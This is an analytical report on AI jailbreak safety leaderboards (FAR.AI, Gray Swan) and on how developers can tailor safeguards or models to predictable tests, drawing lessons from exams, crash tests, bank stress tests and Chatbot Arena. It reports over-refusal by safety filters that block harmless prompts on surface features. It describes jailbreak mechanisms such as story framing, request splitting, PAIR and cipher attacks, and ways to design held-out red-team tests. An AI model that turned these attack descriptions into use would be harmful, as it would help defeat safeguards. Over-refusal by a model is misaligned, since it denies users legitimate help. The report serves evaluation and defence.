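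FAR.AI's test was also too easy to measure further progress by these two companies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks even in their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is safer than GPT-5.5.

The ranking also doesn't measure how much the protections inconvenience ordinary users. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 could answer. Gleave says the service also treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology request and passed it to a less capable model. Blocking whole subjects should work against unfamiliar attackers too, because it depends less on how they word a request, but it also turns away people with harmless questions. OpenAI's service blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests in this way, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak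 for GPT-5.6 Sol in that domain either.

### Grok's ten biology jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or higher number of universal jailbreaks, and the random attacks produced more of them overall.

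The results fit a safeguard specific to biology better than general training to recognise FAR.AI's building blocks. If xAI, which develops Grok, had taught the new model to recognise them wherever they appeared, the same attacks should have become less effective in the other domains too. xAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests that FAR.AI sent to Grok 4.5 without a jailbreak, compared with 39% of the chemical ones and none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Google's service also blocked nearly all biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model. Gleave explains that developers' voluntary commitments focused on biology first, and that dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry.

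The blocking rates are only suggestive, however. Timm and colleagues give no rates for Grok 4.3, so the filter may not have been new. Blocking undisguised requests also doesn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks. xAI's service blocked far more chemical requests than explosives requests, yet chemistry was cheaper to break in the fuller cost estimate. xAI could also have trained a biology filter on disguised requests much like FAR.AI's, in which case part of the gain would be specific to FAR.AI's tests. Running an attack family from outside the 67 building blocks on both versions of Grok would help settle whether it was.

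Chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the attacks are treated as independent. If each of the 500 had a 2% chance of being universal, a second test would find none about once in 24,000 times. But the attacks share building blocks, and the ten may have been near-duplicates that all failed together. The 75% threshold can also make a small change look large, because an attack must work on at least 54 of the 72 requests to count as universal. Ten attacks that slipped from 55 successes to 50 would disappear from the count, although each would still get answers to more than two-thirds of the requests.

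The judge also adds uncertainty because it missed 20 of the 60 biology replies that people had labelled as jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. Ten attacks did reach 75% on Grok 4.3, so the judge must be more reliable on some attacks than on others, but it probably undercounted biology jailbreaks. FAR.AI checked it on replies from Grok 4.3 but not Grok 4.5, so the judge's error rate may differ between the two models.

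It is also unclear whether xAI saw any of FAR.AI's findings between the two tests. Timm and colleagues sent companies an unredacted report before its public release, but they do not say when. A report that included the Grok 4.5 results must have come after the second test, though FAR.AI might have told xAI about Grok 4.3 earlier. Two weeks would leave little time to retrain a model but could be enough to adjust a filter. Most of the techniques were already public, so xAI could also have learned them without FAR.AI.

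### How a published list ages

FAR.AI generally rewrote the public jailbreaks it collected, building new prompts around the same techniques, because it expected developers to have patched the exact wording of widely shared attacks. A developer that had blocked only the familiar wording should therefore do badly in this test. Running the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones would have measured how far developers' fixes depend on wording, but Timm and colleagues report no such comparison.

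FAR.AI adds in the announcement that it deliberately held some attacks back, but gives no reason. Part of the reason may be the resources that adaptive attacks require. Timm and colleagues also removed details of successful jailbreaks from the public report to prevent misuse, though FAR.AI has already given developers an unredacted account of the successful attacks. Attacks that no developer has seen would be valuable in a later test, but FAR.AI does not say that it saved any for this purpose.

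Developers can therefore prepare for the next edition by training their safeguards against the 67 building blocks, even though they cannot memorise all 100 million combinations. FAR.AI encourages something close to this by suggesting generating millions of combinations as data for building safeguards, and turning each jailbreak that red-teamers find into a template for future tests. If developers take this advice, most models may pass before long. A pass would then show that a developer had covered a well-known list, but little about how its model would handle a technique outside that list.

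FAR.AI replies that a pass was never meant to prove a model secure. A model meets its Minimal Standard for Safeguards if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get dangerous help from it. The necessary defences are publicly described and several leading developers already use them, so a developer whose model fails has neglected protection that its competitors already provide.

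This is a good defence of using the test to identify weak models, because a model that fails against a listed attack is vulnerable however its developer prepared. Lazear's case for announced tests also applies, because a fixed list gives a developer with weak safeguards a reason to repair at least the faults on it. The defence is weaker for the ranking, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the models as ranked from least to most secure, which encourages readers to treat a high place as evidence of general security.

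FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks and defences change, and has left adaptive attacks to future versions. Updates will keep the test difficult but make scores from different versions hard to compare. FAR.AI could run each new version on older models for comparison, if the companies still offer those models and have not changed their filters.

Repeated rankings by F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, also show how quickly a developer's position can change. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models. A month later, F5 Labs (2026) placed Grok 4.5 at the bottom and Claude Fable 5 at the top, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. But in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a later model, Grok 4.7, ranks third with a score of 93.31. xAI may have built much better safeguards, or learned to stop the kinds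 of attack F5 Labs uses.

### The disputed Fable 5 bypass

Claude Fable 5's clean result applies to a product that Anthropic had recently repaired. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against searching for software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government banned non-US citizens from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after developing a system with the government to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

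FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after that, so its result cannot show how the original version would have done. The original might have passed. Gleave says FAR.AI would not call a cyber jailbreak universal if it helped an attacker find bugs but not exploit them. If Amazon's jailbreak was limited that way, it would not have counted against the model. Anthropic called it "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did.

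A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous. Gleave thinks universal jailbreaks may get too much attention, because a narrow one that unlocks a single critical step in building a weapon could do a lot of harm. The government evidently took the Fable 5 jailbreak seriously enough to restrict a commercial product. Anthropic responded by asking for a shared industry framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Such a framework might have prevented some of the dispute.

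It is still unknown how broad the repair was. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic said the new system detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. That could describe a general improvement or a filter that works mainly against Amazon's method. FAR.AI's later test is somewhat reassuring because its attacks came from another source and none was universal, but it would not have exposed a second narrow jailbreak.

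### A public tracker and private clients

Gray Swan, the company whose prompt injection tests OpenAI used for Astra, launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%.

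These rates are for one attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, a 2.9% chance of success per attempt becomes a 77% chance of at least one success. The rates also can't be converted into FAR.AI's counts, because a model could fail on 3% of attempts spread across many attacks without having a universal jailbreak, or have one universal jailbreak among hundreds of attacks that never work.

Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so they depend much less on one person's habits than FAR.AI's expert-guided set did. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the competitors broke a model at least once. Competitors did not know which company's model they were attacking, which made it harder to rely on tricks known to work against a particular developer's models.

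Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which should keep its tests useful for longer than a published list. The protection is incomplete because testing a model through a developer's service sends the attacks to the developer's servers. Attacks saved from a contest also don't change when Gray Swan replays them on a later model.

A further difficulty is that the company tests models privately for AI developers and also sells security products. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings and has a published policy for avoiding conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own AI models. There is no obvious sign that NVIDIA received gentler treatment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation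 systems less often* reports that an NVIDIA model was the most vulnerable on the separate benchmark for prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. The lowest rate was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Self-funding and editorial control can reduce the temptation to favour a client, but a developer that pays for private tests can still study Gray Swan's methods. Its next model may then do better on the public tracker than the model of a company that never hired Gray Swan, even if the two resist other attackers equally well. To estimate this advantage, readers would need to know which developers had bought private tests, what they had learned about the attacks, and whether the public benchmarks used attacks from the same families.

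## What happened when other tests became predictable

A school that gives the same exam every year can learn what the questions look like, much as an AI developer that pays for private tests can learn how the testers attack. Education researchers have been measuring the effect of this familiarity since at least the early 1990s. Car makers, banks and AI companies competing on a public leaderboard have also been able to study tests in advance, though the evidence on how they used that knowledge is stronger in some cases than in others.

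### An old exam comes back

In the late 1980s, a large, poor urban school district in the United States tested its third-graders every spring with a commercial multiple-choice exam and published each school's results, which put schools under pressure to do well. Until 1986 the district used an exam that researchers later called Test C, and then it switched to another, Test B. In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools, when teachers no longer had a reason to prepare students for it (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

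The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that time of year, and each tenth of a point represents about one month of school.

| Maths exam | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, its last year in official use | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, given again in 1990 | 3.83 |
| The same 1990 results, compared with a more recent national sample | 3.7 |

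Official scores fell when the exam changed, then fully recovered. But on the old exam, the schools were about four months below their 1986 level. Either the students had become worse at maths or the 1986 scores had also been too high. On the two exams taken in 1990, which give a clearer comparison, the median school scored about six months higher on the one its teachers had prepared for, and five of the 36 schools scored at least a year higher.

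Students might have scored lower because they made less effort on an exam that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. The scores differed by no more than one month or two percentile points, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main cause, although practice on the first version could have hidden some of its effect.

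Test C might also have been harder, so the researchers wrote a new exam that covered the same material as Test B but included open-ended questions. They calibrated its difficulty in two districts that did not use Test B for high-stakes testing. Students in the original district still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on the new exam than on Test B.

The reading results were less consistent. The median school's score barely rose after the switch to Test B, and in 1990 it did about equally well on both exams. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, also objects that the study involved an unidentified district and unidentified tests, which makes it hard for others to check. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because taking part was politically risky, and another district had withdrawn weeks before the testing for that reason.

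### Questions that audit the exam

Later studies also found large score inflation, meaning gains bigger than students' real improvement in the subject, according to Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. They explain it by treating an exam score ζ as a function of many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on. The effective test weight of element i is

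λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

or how much the score rises when a student improves slightly on that element. Each element also has an importance in the subject as a whole, which the exam may not match. Teachers can therefore raise scores by concentrating on elements that count for more in the exam than they do in the subject.

Some teachers respond to a predictable test by dropping topics that rarely appear on it. Their students may improve at the remaining topics, but the total score then overstates how much maths they know. Others coach students on accidental features of the questions. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam recommended memorising the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually had whole-number answers. A student who knew only those ratios could not find the third side of a right triangle with short sides of 2 and 3.

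A separate second exam can expose both problems, but schools rarely have a suitable one. The federal exam that American researchers use most often for this covers only three grades and is not given every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed adding audit items to the main exam. Some would cover important material that the exam normally leaves out, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If students did much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit items, or the gap grew over time, their scores would probably be inflated.

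If exam designers include audit items from the first year, they can measure the items' difficulty before coaching begins, but they must guess which features teachers will exploit. Teachers may also learn to predict the audit items, though rotating several sets reduces that risk.

Designers who wait a few years can study preparation books and write audit items based on them, but by then they may have lost a reliable baseline. Exam boards repeat some questions from year to year to keep scores comparable. If teachers have coached students on the repeated questions, the board will mistake the coaching for learning. It will also judge new audit items to be harder than they are, and so underestimate score inflation. The exam could still show which schools had unusually large gaps between scores on regular and audit items. To recover the baseline, the board could give both kinds of item to students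 elsewhere who had never prepared for the exam, if it could find willing schools.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on maths tests where earlier research had already found inflation. In many of the comparisons, the gap between ordinary and audit items was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and whether a student had just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before. Other comparisons showed no such relationship, so it seems difficult to write items that reliably detect coaching, even when researchers know that scores are inflated. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) recommends that designers plan for accountability pressures from the start, instead of leaving them to whoever later uses the scores.

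### The other side of the car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier, at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash largely misses the front structure that normally absorbs the impact. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, Good.

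IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had a Good rating on the driver side.

| Vehicle | Structure looked the same on both sides | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
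| Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

The RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches farther into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver side, and the door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more intrusion on the passenger side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only near the driver. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, name intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings. Some differences were less meaningful. IIHS says the differences for the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between crashes, and the Encore lost its Good rating because of a gap between airbags.

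The institute also crashed the CR-V and RAV4 on the passenger side in an older test that uses 40% of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver side. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the opposite side, so companies selling the same model worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the quarter-width test. Of the two tests, the RAV4's protection was therefore uneven only in the one that testers ran on a single side. Part of the difference may come from the older test being easier, since it puts more of the load on the car's main front structure.

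The manufacturers had not cheated. IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and many cars carry no front passenger.

Crash records suggest that the improvements also saved drivers' lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of Good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of Poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify the narrow ones. If narrow crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the changes helped only in those crashes, the risk of dying in one would have fallen by 48%. But drivers of Acceptable-rated vehicles were already 11% less likely to die than drivers of Poor-rated ones, so the step from Acceptable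 to Good made little measurable difference.

After IIHS began testing the passenger side, the gap between the driver and passenger sides closed. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars tested had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger side. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated Good on both sides. As Lazear's theory predicts, announcing what a test will cover can work well when the test covers what matters.

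### Showing banks the stress-test models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates each year how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years it disclosed only part of how its models worked. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, the main worry about full disclosure is that banks could "game the result" to lower their capital requirements.

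Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% of their value in a recession, but the Fed's stress test model predicts a 10% loss for the first and only 6% for the second. A bank that knows this can move $100 billion from the first kind to the second, which cuts its predicted losses by $4 billion without changing its real risk. If many banks did this, they would all have the same hidden weakness.

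Banks complained that secrecy let bad models go unchallenged. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024. In their statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they blame flawed models for volatile capital requirements and more expensive credit. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has also criticised the lack of a meaningful way to appeal.

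In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its stress test models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the next test. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* says the plan included publishing the models' equations, variables and assumptions. While the Fed considered the comments, it ran the 2026 test mostly on the previous year's models, and the Federal Reserve (2026) left capital requirements unchanged until 2027.

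*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, using only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks in each test, and the larger loss will count, which should make it harder to prepare for only one shock. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

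Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, warned that the test would lose its credibility and would no longer be an effective way to judge whether the largest banks had enough capital. Bao (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, describes a more radical objection from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, who wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with the test and use it flexibly to find weaknesses. That would remove much of the reward for gaming the test, along with much of the pressure to do well on it. The banking groups welcomed the rules and argued that public scrutiny would make the test more accurate.

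Disclosure will probably correct some errors, but banks have little reason to report those that understate their losses. Researchers can report them, though they have less money at stake. Nobody has yet shown that disclosure led banks to game the test. All the large banks passed in 2026, and Bao reports that they then returned a record amount to shareholders. This could mean that the banks were strong or that the test was easy. The Fed could check for gaming by running a second, unpublished model on the same banks and seeing whether the two models' results diverged over time.

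### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing users answers from two anonymous models and asking which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited records of these comparisons and found that some developers could enter several private versions of a model at once without having to publish all the results. Meta tested 27 private versions before one release and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

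Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A rival that submitted one model would not get this advantage.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't report their best private result. This policy would remove the luck from the published score if that score used only votes cast after the developer had chosen a variant, but it would not change which variant the developer chose. Willison, a blogger who covers AI, found the reply disappointing because he thought it skipped part of the paper's argument.

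The operators also said private testing is a good thing if it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. That defense is reasonable if the ranking only measures what Arena's voters like, but many readers treat it as a ranking of general ability. A developer with 27 attempts can learn what pleases those voters without making the model more capable.

Meta's Maverick model suggests that developers can tailor a model to a predictable test. Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025, but users of the public version thought it was worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites TechCrunch's explanation that Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". By September 2025, LMArena's (2025) policy limited the leaderboard to generally available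 models.

LMArena disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score, saying that the numbers behind it had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9% rather than 8.8%, saying that the paper left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Neither correction affects the count of private variants. The paper established that some developers had many more chances than others, but showing how far their rankings overstated their models' abilities would take a separate test of the same models.

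### What carries over to red teaming

In the school district, a second version of Test B produced almost the same scores as the first. Researchers detected the score inflation only when they used an exam with a different design. A red team could similarly miss inflated safety results if it only writes new prompts for its favourite attack families.

Finding a suitably different test is harder in AI because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks. IIHS knew exactly what it had left out because a car has two sides, and an exam designer can compare the questions with the syllabus. Red teams do have more freedom than exam designers, because they can invent a new attack in the middle of a test, while a fair exam has to stay within what schools are supposed to teach. Held-out attacks are the closest equivalent to audit items, but they too become predictable once a developer has seen enough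 of them.

Narrow improvements also help less against attackers than against accidents. Reinforcing the driver side of cars saved lives even while the passenger side stayed weak, because the side that hits a tree in an accident isn't chosen for its weakness, but an attacker would aim for the weak side.

Students who don't care about a second exam get low scores on it, which makes the inflation look worse than it is. Low effort has the opposite effect in red teaming, because a second team that doesn't try hard finds few jailbreaks and the developer's progress then looks more general than it is.

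AI developers could make the same complaint as the banks, since they can't dispute a result if the testers keep the attack secret. Bank regulators will eventually see real losses in a recession, and IIHS could count deaths on the road. But people who misuse an AI system usually try to hide it, so evaluators may never get a comparable record of what happened outside the test.

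## Testing with attacks the developer has not seen

Without a record of real attacks, evaluators have to use the test itself to work out how far a fix extends beyond the reported attack. One way is to retest in four steps, each using attacks less like those the developer has seen. Suppose a red team has told a newspaper that its crossword chatbot gives away the solution when a reader puts the request inside a detective story.

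### A retest in four steps

The red team first replays the reported prompt word for word. Next it rewords the prompt but keeps the detective story. Then it uses the same mechanism in a new form, such as by asking for the solution in a stage play. Finally it tries an attack family that did not appear in its report, such as splitting the request over several questions. The table assumes that all four attacks worked well on the old version.

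| Reported prompt | Reworded prompt | Same mechanism, new form | Unseen family | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The repair failed or never reached the product |
| Fails | Works | Works | Works | The newspaper blocked the exact wording |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Works | The safeguard recognises detective stories but not fiction in general |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | The repair covers the whole family, a tester-specific gain |
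| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Possibly a general gain, though other unseen families may still work |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | The newspaper improved something else and left the reported fault open |

Real results are success rates, so the pattern will rarely be this clean. The team also needs to run every attack on the old version, with the same number of attempts. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, 20 failures in a row afterward almost certainly mean something has changed. If it worked only 5% of the time, 20 failures in a row would happen 36% of the time even with no change.

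Rewording an attack can weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares incoming prompts with a library of known jailbreaks. To test it, the researchers had a language model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts so that they looked less like the library. The original prompts succeeded 4.9% of the time and the reworded ones 1.4%, perhaps because the synonyms removed whatever had made the prompts effective. A red team that tried only reworded prompts on a new version might therefore conclude that the developer had fixed a weakness when the rewording had only made the attack less effective.

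Relying on one variant of an attack is also risky. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps refining its prompts against another, using three different sets of instructions for the attacking model. The best set broke 69% of the requests on Mistral-7B, a small open model, but 88% of the requests broke under at least one of the three sets. A red team that rebuilds a mechanism should try several forms of it and count a request as broken if any of them works, using the same number of forms on both versions.

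*Rapid Response* (2024) is a benchmark for defences that learn from a few examples of a new jailbreak. For each attack strategy, it provides examples to learn from, fresh examples of the same kind, and modified versions that represent an attacker's attempts to get around the new defence. Comparing a defence's results on the fresh and modified examples shows how far it generalises within one strategy.

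An unseen family of attacks can change how effective a safeguard appears. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests several safeguards against two automated attacks, a genetic search that evolves prompts and a language model that writes them. One safeguard, the guard, looked by far the best against the genetic search, which got past it in 3% of cases. The language model got past it in 19%, although it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request while the genetic search tried 720. But the genetic search was stronger against another safeguard, a prompt that encourages the protected model to refuse. It succeeded in 75% of cases, and the language model succeeded in 7%.

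However, a defence trained on a narrow range of prompts can still block other kinds of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks when trained on three types of harmful prompt, including two types of jailbreak, and 96.4% when trained only on plain harmful requests. It had apparently learned to recognise harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguised them. Both versions also had an over-refusal rate of about 10%, so part of this protection may come from excessive caution.

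### Harmless requests that look like attacks

A chatbot can pass all four steps by refusing anything that resembles an attack. The red team should therefore send harmless requests that share an attack's surface features, such as a request for a detective story about a crossword setter. If the chatbot refuses, it probably learned to avoid detective stories rather than to protect the solution. Such a chatbot would annoy innocent readers and probably miss an attack without those features.

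In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on five prompt-injection filters. They tested the filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, then removed those words and tested again.

| Filter | Harmless prompts refused, with attack words | Refused after removing the words |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
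| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The second test is essential. Deepset refused the most prompts, but the attack words made almost no difference to whether it refused, so it seems to be overcautious in general. PromptGuard2 refused the fewest, but most of its refusals depended on those words.

Li and colleagues also put two harmless questions in one prompt. In a test of general knowledge, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, it refused 4% of the second questions. Injections often come late in a prompt, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came last.

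These tests used only harmless text, so they don't show how many attacks the defences would miss. A developer may also refuse harmless look-alikes on purpose, as Anthropic's service seems to do with biology. The check is therefore most useful when run alongside the unseen family of attacks. If the chatbot refuses harmless detective stories but answers split requests, its safeguard almost certainly depends on surface features.

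### Which attacks to hold back

An early proposal for held-out attacks came from an online forum discussion of a red-teaming competition. One participant suggested withholding 10% of the findings from AI companies and using them later to test the companies' models. Whether those attacks still worked would suggest whether the companies' methods generalise or only fix faults one at a time. The withheld attacks would serve as a holdout set, or as the audit items do in a school exam.

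The participant called this a naive version of the idea, and its value depends heavily on which 10% of the prompts the organisers withhold. Suppose a competition produces 1,000 successful prompts against the crossword chatbot, 200 from each of five attack families. If the organisers withhold 100 at random, the newspaper still receives about 180 from each family. Suppose it then cuts the success rate of all five families from 50% to 2% but leaves other families unchanged. The held-out prompts will succeed 2% of the time, which looks like a general gain. If the organisers had withheld one whole family instead, the newspaper would have fixed only the other four, and the held-out prompts would still succeed 50% of the time.

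A few reworded copies of each attack are enough to spoil a random split. If every attack appears in three wordings and the organisers withhold each prompt with a 10% chance, the developer will have at least one of the other two wordings for 99% of the withheld prompts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how the split between training and test data affects the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He trained the classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. He tested them both on new examples from the datasets used in training and on a whole dataset left out of training. A standard score, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text, fell from 99.6% in the first test to 91.2% in the second.

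Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Fomin suspected that the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets themselves, and a separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. But removing the features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the results, so he does not claim that they caused the gap. His datasets differ in formatting and topic as well as attack method, so the gap doesn't directly measure how well protection carries over to new attack families. Fomin works for Zenity, an AI security company that may have an interest in showing that existing detectors are weak.

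Choosing the harmful requests requires as much care as choosing the attack methods. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public attack collection whose prompts all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added at the end. A detector could do well on new prompts from this collection just by recognising the request. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

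A split by family can still produce an easy test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), researchers left out each of four attack families in turn and trained a detector on the rest. It caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing families, with no false alarms. The detector may generalize well, but the families may also have much in common, because the researchers defined each one by the tool or earlier paper that produced it, and all four try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Before treating a family as unseen, evaluators should check that its attacks exploit a weakness the developer doesn't already know about.

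Evaluators also need to report results separately for each attack family. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) reports that a defence cut the median harmfulness score from 9 to 2 for replies to cipher attacks, but only from 10 to 8 for replies to attacks found by random search.

### Test sets that evaluators can replace

Held-out attacks become less useful as tests the more they are used, so even a reserve like FAR.AI's eventually runs out. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce new test sets automatically.

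The researchers started with 200 harmful requests and four small open models, called development models. They ran four published attack methods against these models to create a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then scored each prompt by the number of development models it broke, and used the 500 highest-scoring prompts as the test set. On ten other models, which had played no part in the selection, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

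The 500 most successful prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests. When Zhang and colleagues instead picked the best prompt for each request in turn, they covered every request, but the average success rate fell to 73.3%.

They also built a second test set that shared no prompts with the first. When the ten models were ranked on each set, 41 of the 45 possible pairs came out in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.822). An evaluator could therefore replace a set that developers had seen with one that gives similar results.

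However, a new prompt can still use an old kind of attack. The ten models were new to the test, but the attack methods were public, and the models' developers could have trained against all of them. An attack that works on many models probably exploits a common weakness, which developers are more likely to know about. Replacing the prompts but keeping the methods resembles the rewording step of the retest, or at best the rebuilding step. To test an unseen family, evaluators have to add an attack method that the developer doesn't know.

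Success on ordinary models also doesn't guarantee success on well-defended ones. Zhang and colleagues write that their prompts broke every model they tested more than 60% of the time, but one of their tables lists a variant of Llama 3 8B at 7.0%. The rate for the larger Llama 3.1 70B was 93.8%. A test set selected partly by using four weak models may be too easy for the models whose progress evaluators most want to measure.

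### When the judge makes the difference

Even a new attack can give a misleading result if the judge scores the replies inaccurately. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed that uneven judge errors can make two equally safe systems look different. Such errors can also make two equally effective attack families look different. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add meaningless text may produce more confused replies, which judges mistake for harmful ones.

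Suppose 10% of attacks on the repaired crossword chatbot succeed, in both the reported family and an unseen one. On the reported family, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies, so it measures a success rate of 10.8%. On the unseen family, it catches 70% of the successes and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless replies, so it measures 20.5%. The red team would conclude that the newspaper had made a tester-specific gain, although the chatbot resists both families equally well. If the judge instead missed most of the successes in the unseen family, a repair that worked only against the reported family would appear to work against both.

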